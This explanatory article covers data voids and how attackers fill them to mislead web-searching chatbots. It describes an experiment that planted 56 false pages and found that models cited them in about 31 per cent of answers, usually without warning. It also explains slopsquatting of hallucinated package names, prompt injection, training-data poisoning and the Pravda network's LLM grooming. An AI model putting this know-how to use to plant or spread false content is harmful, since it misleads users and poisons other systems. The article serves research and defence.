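# How Attackers Fill the Gaps in What AI Models Know

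## What a data void is and how a model comes to depend on one

A data void is a search term or question for which little or no good information exists online. Most data voids do no harm, because hardly anyone searches for the term. They become harmful when someone with a product to sell or a story to spread publishes the only pages on the term and then gets people to look it up. This problem first appeared in search engines and now also affects chatbots that search the web. Language models can also create a variant of it by producing a web address or software name that nobody has registered, since whoever registers the name then decides what the user receives.

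*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger in search with Ulvexa, a supplement that does not exist. A disinformer picks the name because nothing on the web mentions it, then publishes a few pages praising the supplement. The disinformer also joins a forum for parents, claims that only Ulvexa helped their child, and urges the others to look it up. When a parent asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children, the chatbot searches, finds only the disinformer's pages, and writes a confident-sounding answer with several links.

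Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for help with an unusual kind of invoice file. The assistant writes some code and adds a command to install a package, a ready-made piece of software, whose name joins the file format to the word "reader". The model made up the name, but an attacker who sent the same assistant similar requests last month got the same name and published a password-stealing program under it. The command installs that program without an error, and the programmer notices nothing odd.

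A "referent void" is a word, name or address that a model is asked about or produces, but that has nothing reliable behind it yet. The term is not an established one. It covers both what search researchers call data voids and what security researchers call hallucinated names, which are identifiers that a model produces although nothing exists under them.

### From a search contest to a security problem

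In 2004 a company named DarkBlue ran a contest for search consultants. The prize would go to whoever got a page to the top of Google's results, and kept it there, for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had appeared nowhere on the web. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), the consultants swamped the web with the phrase and bought matching domain names, but lost to a blogger, Anil Dash, who wrote one post and asked readers to link to it. With those links, one post was enough to take first place for a previously unused phrase, and it still ranked first fifteen years later.

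In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), danah boyd, the research institute's founder, describes how forum users in 2016 discussed ways to dominate Google by capturing terms that few people used. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, saw conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups refine the technique. Brands had long claimed unusual words to lead customers to a single website, but these groups surrounded a term with pages, videos and posts so that a curious person would keep finding more. Golebiewski called the gaps "data voids". Google uses the term "information gap", which boyd says is because a Microsoft employee coined "data void".

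Golebiewski and boyd (2018) gave the first full account of data voids in *Data Voids*. Their clearest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly filler that weather, property and directory services generate for every US town. Almost nobody searched for the place, so the engines also had few past searches to learn from. Anyone could have reached the first page of results by writing some new pages and optimising them a little, and fewer than 3 per cent of Bing queries lead to anyone opening the second page. Designers had built the search engines of the time to return something, and none ever showed a message that too little information existed.

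### The five types

Golebiewski and boyd listed three types of data void in 2018. One type needed no attacker. For example, an image search for "CEO" returned dozens of white men because stock photographers had labelled few other people that way. The 2019 version of *Data Voids* lists five types, which later researchers have mostly adopted: breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries.

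Breaking news opens a data void suddenly. On 5 November 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. *The Fragmentation of Truth* (boyd, 2019) recounts that nobody seemed to have searched for the town in the previous two years. The first searchers found property listings and census figures. Google had little recent material, so it drew on Twitter and Reddit, where far-right groups were already posting that the gunman belonged to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement. The groups also used fake accounts to suggest this to journalists. One of these journalists exposed the campaign in Newsweek. The headline began with the false claim and ended by attributing it to far-right media, but Google's results page cut off the attribution.

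Such a void closes once newspapers have written enough, but sometimes that happens after most people have stopped searching. In *The spike and the long tail*, EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) compared search volumes with the publication times of news articles. The Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or even days after the searches had died down, while some smaller outlets were quicker. From talking to reporters, EC and colleagues also concluded that "void" overstates how little information is available at such moments, because searchers find true eyewitness reports mixed with the rumours.

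Strategic new terms take longer to prepare. After the shooting at Sandy Hook school in 2012, conspiracy theorists began to call survivors and bereaved parents "crisis actors", claiming that the government had hired them to fake the massacre. Emergency trainers already used the phrase for people who play victims in drills. The theorists gave it a new meaning and spent years publishing videos and posts that used it. In February 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper interviewed a student, David Hogg, who denied being a crisis actor. Viewers who looked up the phrase found the material the theorists had published.

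The types overlap, as the phrase "black on white crime" shows. Golebiewski and boyd classed it under problematic search terms in 2018, while Guerra and colleagues, like EC and colleagues, treat it as a strategic new term. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in June 2015, wrote in his manifesto that he had typed those words into Google and had never been the same since. The first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Nobody outside white supremacist circles was making websites with that phrase. Only Roof's own account tells us how much the search changed him, and boyd has since argued against blaming algorithms for radicalisation without looking at who built the content and why a lonely person wanted it. What happened next is better documented. After news coverage of the manifesto, searches for the phrase returned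 better pages, and white nationalists moved on to a different wording.

Outdated terms open a void slowly, because writers stop using a word before searchers do. According to boyd, racial justice movements had largely abandoned the term "social justice" and no longer produced new material under it. A teenager who typed it into YouTube in 2019 would find a video from PragerU, a conservative media organisation, that presented the term as propaganda. Search systems favour recent material, which helps anyone still publishing material that uses an old term.

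When a concept is fragmented, the searcher's choice of words determines which material appears. During a Catholic Church scandal in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially led to separate clusters of pages with different political slants. A search engine cannot simply merge such clusters. On YouTube, boyd found a similar split between "Vatican pedophiles" and "Vatican homosexuality", and thought it responsible of the company to keep those two apart because joining them would equate homosexuality with child abuse. But this separation meant that people who looked into the same scandal came away with different accounts of it.

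Problematic queries contain a false or hateful premise. The standard example is "Did the Holocaust happen?" Historians have written extensively about the Holocaust, but few people make videos for someone who asks that question, and in 2019 YouTube's top result was a denier's video. Commenters directed viewers to a longer film that denial groups considered their best recruiting tool.

In a passage that Nieman Lab quotes, Golebiewski and boyd judge data voids around problematic queries and forgotten terms much easier for search companies to deal with than those around strategic terms or breaking news. A search engine can demote a bad page, but it cannot show a good one that nobody has written, so the remedies depend on writers as well as engineers.

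### Priming

An attacker who has filled a void still needs people to search for the term. Priming means using talk or posts elsewhere to lead people to ask about it. It can happen on talk radio, in a WhatsApp group or under a video, and it usually takes the form of an invitation to do one's own research. Francesca Tripodi, a colleague of boyd's, observed conservative Evangelicals, including at a Virginia Bible study where the pastor turned from scripture to a tax bill. She found that pastors and radio hosts would ask listeners to search for specific terms to confirm what they had just heard. People primed in this way tend to trust the results because they found them themselves, and to forget who gave them the search term.

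The attacker needs users to include a particular term in their question, but doesn't need to control the rest of the wording or the tone. A parent who asks a chatbot which supplements are safe for children will probably never see the Ulvexa pages, because thousands of better pages compete to answer that question. If the parent asks about Ulvexa by name, the better pages no longer compete.

Journalists can prime an audience without meaning to. For every term EC and colleagues studied, some mainstream coverage came before searches peaked, and that coverage then filled the void with reliable pages. They could not determine from their data whether the Cooper interview did more to expose the "crisis actor" story or to advertise it, and it is hard to see what data would settle the question.

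### How a web-searching model writes its answer

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. A model with web search can also run searches and write its answer from the pages it retrieves. This is one form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model supplements its training with documents fetched when the question is asked. Google describes the steps for its Gemini models in its developer documentation, and other companies' systems work similarly.

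The model first analyses the prompt to decide whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it sends the search engine one or more queries, which may differ from the user's wording. The system ranks the results, selects some, and may search again. The model then combines the selected material into an answer and adds links to specific passages. In Google's example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. The model searches for the winner and writes two sentences, the first with a link to Al Jazeera and the second with a link to UEFA, which runs the tournament.

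A data void affects each of these steps. A model tends to search the web when a term was missing from its training data, so it relies most on search when search has the least to offer. The query will almost certainly include the attacker's term, because nothing else in the prompt identifies the subject. Ranking only orders the pages that are available, so if all three are bad, a bad page still comes first. The finished answer about Ulvexa looks just like the one about football, with two sentences and two links, but both links lead to the disinformer's pages.

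Guerra and colleagues distinguish four things that can happen to a page in this process. The answer may cite the page, giving both its content and a link, use the content without a link, list the link without the content, or leave the page out. The second outcome is the worst for a reader, who then has a false claim and no way to see where it came from.

This can happen without an attacker. In May 2024, users of Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, shared an answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had asked Google that before, and hardly any page discussed it seriously. A satirical article did discuss it, and the summary linked to a copy on the website of a geological software company. In *AI Overviews* (2024), Google attributed the episode to a data void and maintained that its summaries generally do not make things up, because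 they show only what top web results support. That defence is partly fair, because the system did not invent the advice, but the top result it relied on was satire.

An ordinary results page can show a searcher that good sources are missing. Someone who sees three unknown blogs, a fringe forum and a page of automatic filler, but no newspaper, hospital or government site, has reason to be suspicious before opening any of them. Google has also put warnings at the top of some results pages. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries from social media to find out when these banners appear. They describe three kinds of banner, for results that are low quality, low relevance or changing quickly. A written answer replaces the list of results with fluent prose, so the reader can no longer see how few good sources there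 were.

The old results page had limits too. Truncation on such a page turned the Newsweek headline into a false report, and the Republican voters whom Tripodi interviewed compared candidates by reading Google's snippets without opening any links. A model can also restore the warning by stating that it found no other source, as the models sometimes did in the experiment in which Guerra and colleagues planted 56 false web pages. But the reader then depends on the model to point out a gap that they could have noticed themselves in a list of results.

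### How a model invents a name, and who answers to it

Without a lookup, a model has no list of existing names to consult. It generates text in small pieces called tokens, each time choosing among likely continuations of what stands there already. If a package name consists of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, and $c$ is the conversation so far, the model gives the name the probability

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

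The probability a model gives a name is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and nothing in that calculation depends on whether the name exists. This hardly matters for a famous package, because the training data contained its name so often that the right tokens are by far the most likely. For a rare task, the training data contained few or no package names, but it contained thousands of examples of how programmers name things, such as by combining a prefix for the language, a word for the file format and a word for the job. Tokens that follow those habits are also likely, and together they make a name that looks right. The same is true of web addresses, which tend to combine a company's name with a word such as "login" or "support" and a familiar ending.

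Registering an invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model repeats the name in other conversations. Because a model tends to name things the same way when it gets similar requests, some invented names recur often enough that researchers have measured the rates.

Software installers fetch files by name from a registry, which is a public catalogue. PyPI serves Python programmers and npm serves JavaScript programmers, while ClawHub holds skills, small bundles of instructions that an agent (a model that can run commands, fetch files or install software) downloads to learn a task. The installer sends the registry a name, and the registry returns the files uploaded by the holder of that name. If nobody holds a name the model suggested, the installer stops with an error, and the user learns that the model was wrong. But in general the first person to claim a free name gets it, and once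 an attacker has done so, the installer downloads the attacker's files instead of showing an error. Many package formats also let the publisher include code that runs during installation, so the harm can be done before the programmer uses the package.

Web addresses work in much the same way. Anyone can rent an unclaimed domain, such as a bank's name with an extra word before ".com". When a user clicks on a link, the browser looks up the domain in the domain name system. The servers for ".com" direct it to a server that the domain's holder has chosen, and that server supplies the numerical address of the holder's machine. No step checks whether the site has any connection with the bank. The padlock in the browser shows only that the connection is encrypted and leads to whoever controls the domain, and an attacker who controls a domain can obtain one. But an outsider cannot register an address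 inside the bank's own domain, so if the model gets the main name right and invents only the part after the slash, the user lands on the bank's error page.

A bad result is therefore harder to correct in a name lookup than in a web search. A page about Ulvexa has to appear in the search results and the model has to select it, and a better page can later displace it. A registered name has only one holder, so an exact match always returns that holder's files. The attacker also doesn't need priming, because the model's own answer gives the user the name.

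### Typosquatting, prompt injection and poisoned training data

Typosquatting is one of three older or better-known attacks that resemble these but need different defences. The attacker registers a near-misspelling of a popular name and waits for people to type it by mistake. Because every such name is close to a real one, a company can list the likely misspellings and a registry can block or review them. A hallucinated name may not closely resemble any existing name, in which case a check for near-misspellings will miss it. Registering software packages under hallucinated names is called slopsquatting.

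Prompt injection places instructions in text that a model will retrieve, often where a human reader would not see them, in the hope that the model will follow them as if they came from the user. The pages in a data-void exploit make ordinary claims in ordinary prose and contain no instructions. The model is working as its makers intended when it finds these pages and reports their content. Guerra and colleagues stress this difference because a filter that looks for hidden commands or obvious search spam would not detect such pages. They also distinguish data-void exploits from attacks that insert poisoned documents into a RAG system's internal collection, because those attacks require access to the collection, while anyone can publish a web page.

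Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker gets material into the text a model learns from. The effect stays in the model's weights even after the source goes offline. Poisoning is slow and uncertain because the attacker has to wait for the next model, and the developer's filters may remove the material. A data-void exploit can work as soon as search systems find the attacker's page, but it weakens when that page disappears or better ones are published.

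Attackers can combine all of these methods. If a page is the only source on a term, a model that searches for the term will very likely retrieve that page, along with any instructions hidden in it. Pages that stay online long enough may enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat the claim without searching. Flooding the web with content to try to influence what models say is called LLM grooming. A hallucinated package name that is one letter away from a real one will also catch people who mistype the real name. A name that a model has just invented is also a data void, so a programmer who searches for the package before installing it may find only the attacker's description.

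## An experiment that planted 56 false web pages

Golebiewski and boyd described data voids that people had already exploited. Those cases can't be used to estimate how often an attempt works, because nobody records the failures. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, measured this in 2026 by carrying out the attack themselves. They invented 56 topics that the web had little or nothing about, published one false page on each, and questioned three chatbots about them. Content from the planted pages, or a link to them, appeared in 31 per cent of the answers. How often this happened depended heavily on which site hosted the page. The tone of the question and the features of the page had no detectable effect.

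### Building and checking the voids

Two of the researchers drafted 90 seeds, each stating an invented claim in a line or two. The seeds covered business, health, law, politics and technology, as well as all five types of data void. Each seed came with three to five trace markers, made-up names, facts or phrases that would show that the AI had used the page if they appeared in its answer. The rest of the team voted on the seeds, and after three meetings 56 remained, with ten to twelve for each type of void.

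To check whether a topic was really empty, the team asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything it could find on it. A seed passed if the model searched the web and found little or nothing. For fragmented concepts, such as a new name for two-factor authentication, the model instead had to find material on the original concept, because a new name only works as a fragment if one can still tell what it refers to. The team rejected "hysteria" as a candidate for an outdated term because it is still in use, and dropped anything that might reinforce an existing harmful story, such as claims about hidden vaccine side effects.

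Before launch, the researchers asked ChatGPT neutral questions about 23 of the voids. It denied the claim in 17 answers. In the other 6, it related the question to a real concept, and 3 of those answers added unsupported claims. These checks are good evidence that the topics were voids for ChatGPT, but weaker evidence for the other two models, which may search differently.

ChatGPT-5.2 also wrote the pages. Each was 700 to 1,000 words long, looked like a professional publication and had the void's key term in its title. The team tested generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and structuring a page so that AI answers are more likely to use or cite it. They gave 46 pages five features that seemed to make this more likely: accurate technical terms, statistics, citations of outside sources, a summary near the top, and a note on safety or limitations. They removed all five from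 the other 10 pages.

The team also divided the pages by how visible their sites were. The 20 high-visibility pages went on a site that was more than six years old, had links from other sites, and was set up for automatic indexing by Google. The 21 medium-visibility pages went on new sites at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and the team submitted those sites to Google by hand. The 15 low-visibility pages went on similar new sites that nobody submitted.

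Google indexed the first two groups within two days, but the AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach the high-visibility site. The team then questioned the models daily until the results settled, which it defined as the first day on which more than 80 per cent of the voids had the same outcome as in the previous run, for every model. That was 25 days after launch. With three versions of each question and three models, the 56 voids gave 504 answers. The team used ChatGPT-5.2 through its website with memory switched off. It used Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro through programming interfaces, after checking that these matched the public versions. Even so, only 66 to 77 per cent of the voids, depending on the model, kept the same outcome throughout the last five days.

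### The red aircraft

One seed combined a real event, the 2026 Singapore Airshow, with the invented claim that small aircraft are always red. It passed the ethical check because the claim was harmless and did not allege that anything had happened at the show. The team rejected another seed, about a fictional aircraft that outperformed its competitors, because people looking up real aircraft might have come across it.

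The finished page looked like a news article, with an author, a date and a place. It opened with the real airshow, then described a fictional professor whose safety study found that red stands out best in humid haze. The professor's name, the study's title and a technical phrase about contrast served as trace markers. The page had all five GEO features.

The experiment assumed that the user had already been primed, perhaps by a social media post claiming that all the small aircraft at the show were red. The simulated user then told the chatbot they had been at the airshow and asked why so many small aircraft were red, taking the false claim for granted. An excited version of the question added curiosity, and a sceptical version added doubt.

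This void produced nine answers. Six cited the page with a link in the text, two only listed its address among the sources, and one left it out. When an answer neither cited nor listed the page, the team used trace markers or invented statistics to tell whether it had used the page. Scripts found the links, ChatGPT-5.2 looked for unlinked content, and a researcher checked every case ChatGPT-5.2 reported.

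### How often the pages got through

Of the 504 answers, 144 cited a planted page, 5 used one without a link and 7 only listed one, for a total of 156 successes (31.0 per cent). The five answers that used a page without a link, the worst outcome for a reader, all came from Gemini. None of the 135 answers about low-visibility pages contained anything from those pages. Excluding those answers, the success rate was 42.3 per cent.

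Of the 41 pages with medium or high visibility, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine answers. The most successful page, which presented green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi as coordinated political branding, appeared in all nine. Another page on the same kind of site claimed that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside, and no answer included it.

| Visibility | Pages | Gemini 3 Flash | ChatGPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | All three |
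|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 78.3% | 38.4% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| Medium | 21 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To separate the influences, Guerra and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability that a page succeeds, the model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{type}}+\beta_{\text{visibility}}+\beta_{\text{features}}+\beta_{\text{model}}+\beta_{\text{tone}}+\beta_{\text{area}}+u_q$$

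where $u_q$ allows void $q$ to be easier or harder to exploit than the others for reasons that the other terms miss. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success, so a 25 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 3. Raising $e$ to the power of one of the $\beta$ terms gives an odds ratio, the number by which that condition multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 would turn 1 to 3 into 2 to 3, which is a 40 per cent chance. In this study, each ratio compares one condition with the average of all the conditions of the same kind.

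The odds ratio was 17.5 for high visibility, 3.4 for medium and 0.02 for low. No low-visibility page succeeded, so the data set no lower limit on its ratio, and the exact value depends on how the researchers fitted the model. The low ratio also pulls down the average against which the other two are measured, which inflates them. Comparing high visibility directly with medium avoids most of this problem, and the odds of success were about five times as high for high visibility.

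Among the types of void, breaking news had the highest odds ratio, at 3.57, and problematic queries had the lowest, at 0.29. The breaking-news pages got into 49 per cent of their answers and the problematic-query pages into 19 per cent. Strategic new terms reached 33 per cent, outdated terms 29 and fragmented concepts 27, and none of these three differed significantly from the average in the regression. The researchers suggest that breaking-news pages gain from being recent and tied to a real event, and that loaded questions make models more cautious, but they did not test either explanation.

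Differences between individual voids accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation that the regression left unexplained, so some topics were much easier to exploit than others for reasons nobody has identified.

### What visibility consists of

High visibility combined an old domain, incoming links, existing pages and automatic indexing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Guerra and colleagues consider visibility expensive because old and reputable domains are scarce. But an attacker may be able to get it by posting on sites that already have it. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied ten Chinese and Western AI search services in March and April 2026. They first recorded which websites the services cited most, then tried to open accounts and post on 22 of the platforms behind those sites. Both steps were easy or moderately difficult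 on 15 of them.

They also wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known places, posting one article in each pair on a platform that the services often cited and the other on a platform they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, content from the often-cited platform appeared in an answer first. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts before any service picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site brought no citation within a week. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the host matters, but they also suggest that a free account on an often-cited platform can replace an old domain.

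The effect of visibility also depended on the model. Planted pages on the high-visibility site got into Gemini's answers about twice as often as ChatGPT's, but those on the new GitHub sites got into ChatGPT's answers three times as often as Gemini's. The same pages were available to all the models, so differences between topics cannot explain this reversal.

Links from other websites may be part of the reason. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tracked 468,037 citations over 90 days in answers to commercial questions from small ChatGPT and Gemini models. Among pages of the same website, those with one standard deviation more linking sites (a typical amount of variation) had 33.7 per cent more citations from Gemini but only 3.7 per cent more from ChatGPT. The study counted links to individual pages, whereas the old site in the planting experiment had links to the site as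 a whole, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Tone, model and page features

The user's tone, the choice of model and the GEO features had no significant effect in the regression. Success rates were 33.9 per cent for excited questions, 31.0 for neutral ones and 28.0 for sceptical ones. They were 33.3 per cent for Gemini and 29.8 for each of the other two models.

A result like this can mean there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Guerra and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude effects above a chosen size. For all three factors, they could exclude a doubling or halving of the odds relative to the factor's average. When they tightened the limit to 1.5 times, the page features still passed, but tone and model did not pass as a whole. Because the limit applies to each condition's distance from the average, two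 conditions on opposite sides of the average can differ by more than the limit. The best estimate is that an excited question had about 1.7 times the odds of a sceptical one.

The table shows that Gemini was the riskiest of the three models when the false page was on an old site and the safest when it was on a new one. The models' averages were still equal because there were 20 pages of one kind and 21 of the other, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The regression had no term for this interaction between model and site age. If attackers mostly used old domains, the choice of model would matter a good deal. But a user who asks about an unfamiliar term can't know which kind of site the attacker chose, so the practical advice hardly changes.

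The limit on how much the page features could help is less certain than it looks. Each void had only one page, so pages with and without the features covered different topics, and some topics were much easier to exploit than others. With only ten pages in the smaller group, that variation alone implies nearly twice the uncertainty that the fitted model gives. The fitting method tends to understate uncertainty in such cases, and the researchers caution that their estimates may depend on that method. A large benefit from the features is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

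The content of a question may matter more than its tone. The team added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, to simulate a user who had learned more of the disinformer's vocabulary. The success rate across the three models rose from 31.0 to 38.7 per cent. Asking the model to look for newer discussions instead raised the rate from 31.0 to 33.9 per cent, but did not change it for ChatGPT. The team reported no significance test for these differences.

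### How often the models warned the user

A link to a false page does less harm if the model adds that no other source supports the claim. The team looked for any hedge or warning near the planted content in the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page. Only 40 (26.8 per cent) had one. The other 109, or 21.6 per cent of all 504 answers, passed the content on without any sign of doubt.

That figure of about one in five measures the danger better than the 31 per cent, which counts every citation as a success for the attacker. The 31 per cent includes an answer that linked to the page but advised against relying on it, and seven answers that merely listed a page.

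Tone matters more by this measure. Sceptical questions led to a warning in 41 per cent of the relevant answers, excited ones in 25 per cent and neutral ones in 16 per cent. Sceptical users also received slightly fewer answers with planted content. As a result, 15 per cent of sceptical questions got an answer that contained planted content without a warning, compared with 25 per cent of neutral ones. Guerra and colleagues did not test this combined difference, and they describe scepticism as a weak protection. It still seems worthwhile, since it takes the user only a few words.

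The models also differed in how often they warned users. When asked sceptical questions, ChatGPT gave a warning in 7 of the 13 answers that cited a planted page, and Gemini in 5 of the 17 that cited or used one. When asked neutral questions, Gemini gave a warning in 1 of 18 answers. Breaking-news content, which got into answers most often, also drew warnings more often than average, while content about outdated terms drew them less often. Users who ask about an old legal or medical term with a new meaning may therefore be less likely to get a warning than those who ask about a recent event, such as a trade fair.

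Even a citation without a warning does not prove that the false claim reached the reader. The team counted an answer as citing a page if it linked to it, so some of the 144 answers with citations may have contained little of the page's content. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption (2026)* distinguishes whether a source is selected from how much it influences the text, and reports that the two often diverge. Liu and colleagues found that once a service had begun to cite their posts about a fabricated product, 36.4 per cent of its answers cited them, but only 4.7 per cent contained one of the invented details. For a fabricated concept, the figures were 62.9 and 32.2 per cent.

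### Why the page features had no visible effect

The five features came from a side experiment whose results had looked promising. Guerra and colleagues collected 15 page features from earlier research, ranging from statistics and expert quotes to keyword stuffing, and tested them on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions that make a model search the web. Each question comes with a list of pages that contain relevant information, so the team could compare the listed pages that ChatGPT retrieved with those it missed, and the retrieved pages it cited with those it did not. They could see the retrieved pages because ChatGPT's website exposed them in its underlying data in September and October 2025. The team reported this exposure to OpenAI.

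Pages with accurate technical terms had more than double the odds of being retrieved, as did pages with statistics, and both features were also associated with higher odds of being cited. Pages that cited outside sources had about a third higher odds of being retrieved and a fifth higher odds of being cited. A safety note was associated with higher odds of retrieval only, and an early summary with higher odds of citation only. Pages with fluent prose had a third lower odds of being retrieved and two fifths lower odds of being cited.

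The result for fluent prose is questionable. It is hard to see why a search system would penalise good grammar, so fluent pages probably differed from the others in some way that the 15 features did not capture. The same could be true of the features that appeared to help, since pages with statistics and precise terminology may be common on websites that models already favour.

Chen and Koudas found this pattern. Across different websites, pages with a summary box had 20.9 per cent more citations, and pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1 per cent more. Neither difference was significant between pages of the same website. Popular websites used these devices more, so the comparison across websites attributed the effect of popularity to the devices. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models? (2026)*, an analysis of two million AI citations, supports the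 same conclusion. Knowing a page's features as well as its domain increased the explained share of variation in citations by at most 13 percentage points.

Competition probably matters too. The best-known claim for GEO is that adding citations raises the visibility of a low-ranked page by 115.1 per cent. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, traces this number to an experiment by the researchers who coined the term GEO. They gave a model the top five search results for a question, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer drew on each. The fifth result gained 115.1 per cent, while the first lost 30.3 per cent under the same treatment. The five shares added up to 100, so one page could gain only at the expense of the others. In a data void, the planted page may have no rivals to take a share from.

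The test also gave the model all five pages, so it could not show whether rewriting a page makes it easier to find. Martinez found no study that demonstrated a lasting effect on how easily pages are found across platforms. Retrieval seems to matter more. Chen and Koudas sent their questions through ChatGPT again and recorded its searches. It cited only pages that its own search had returned, and retrieval explained 32 per cent of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, compared with 2.8 per cent for page features. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *C-SEO Bench*, using more than 1,900 queries about products, news and other subjects. Most of the rewriting methods they tested had little effect, and a page's position among the documents given to the model mattered far more.

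In the comparison within websites, pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked still had more citations. All 56 planted pages had this advantage, because each had the void's key term in its title and discussed it at length. The experiment therefore didn't vary the feature that seems to matter most, only features that seem to matter little. An attacker gets the most useful kind of optimisation just by writing about the term.

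### Whether the effect needs a void

Every question in the experiment contained the planted term or claim. This follows from the idea of priming, but it means the 31 per cent applies only to people the attacker has already persuaded to ask such a question. The experiment cannot show how many people that would be.

The team also did not plant false pages on well-covered topics, so the success rate has no baseline. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a fair comparison would be difficult. Success varied so much among the voids that the choice of topics alone could produce a difference, and spreading falsehoods about a subject such as vaccines would raise ethical problems. Their closest test was a single void that tied an absurd claim about an acrylic-nail business to the heavily covered Epstein files. Its page got into one of nine answers, which is too little evidence to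 support a conclusion.

Liu and colleagues made a better comparison by also publishing posts that took a position on a widely discussed topic. Once a service had begun to cite their posts, it cited them in 62.9 per cent of its answers on the fabricated concept and 18.8 per cent of those on the established topic. Eight of the ten services cited the posts on the fabricated concept within a week, and only three cited those on the established topic. These results are consistent with the idea that attackers benefit when a topic has little existing discussion. But the topics and the kinds of question also differed, and the researchers say they cannot isolate a single cause.

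They also repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and forms of entertainment. The services cited the posts in 32.4 per cent of 2,100 answers. This is close to the 31 per cent from Abu Dhabi, but the agreement is partly luck because the models, the hosts and the number of pages per topic all differed. The replication shows that more than three models cite false content about invented topics.

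Other experiments show that false pages can mislead models on topics where good information exists. In *The Synthetic Web (2026)*, researchers built an artificial internet and put one plausible false article at the top of the search results. AI agents searching it performed much worse, even though they could also reach correct evidence. *Is Deep Research Reliable? (2026)* tested agents that write long research reports. When a single misleading document was added, the agents adopted a false conclusion 54.7 per cent of the time on average, up from zero. The document's rank in the search results made little difference.

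So a false page can mislead a model even without a data void. But in both experiments, the researchers placed the false document where the agents would find it. A real attacker would have to compete with existing pages for that place on a busy topic, but would face little competition in a data void.

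## The Pravda network and Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, is far less selective than the team in Abu Dhabi, which chose its topics and wrote one page for each. The network's software copies Russian propaganda into dozens of languages, and some of the copies land in data voids, where chatbots find and cite them. Some researchers see this as successful LLM grooming, the deliberate flooding of the web to sway models, while others attribute it to the data voids themselves.

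### Millions of articles and few readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 as part of a larger group of sites it called Portal Kombat. It linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The Pravda network then had five sites aimed at European countries. These sites had posted over 150,000 articles in less than three months. By early 2025 the network had 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025).

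Most of the sites target a country, from France to Burkina Faso. Others target a language, an organisation such as NATO or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. None publishes original articles. Software copies material from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates it, and often posts it on many sites at once. Nobody seems to check the results. An article on the Taiwanese site spelled the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", as a literal transcription from Russian would.

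The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated the network's output by counting articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours. The sites averaged 213 articles each, which the group scaled up to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site published over half of the articles in the sample. It is probably also too low, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The American site posted 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

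Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, their pictures overlapped, and scrolling sometimes failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended readers were probably machines, such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and for training data. It used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda aimed at these machines.

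It also suggested two other motives, which could both apply. The network may want to fill the web with material for others to quote, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Wikipedia articles used Pravda pages as sources. ChatGPT and Gemini also used Pravda material without mentioning the network's links to Russia.

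The sites' neglect suggests but does not prove that they were intended for machines. A contractor paid per article would also produce huge numbers of pages without caring who read them. The American Sunlight Project adds that the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. But NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

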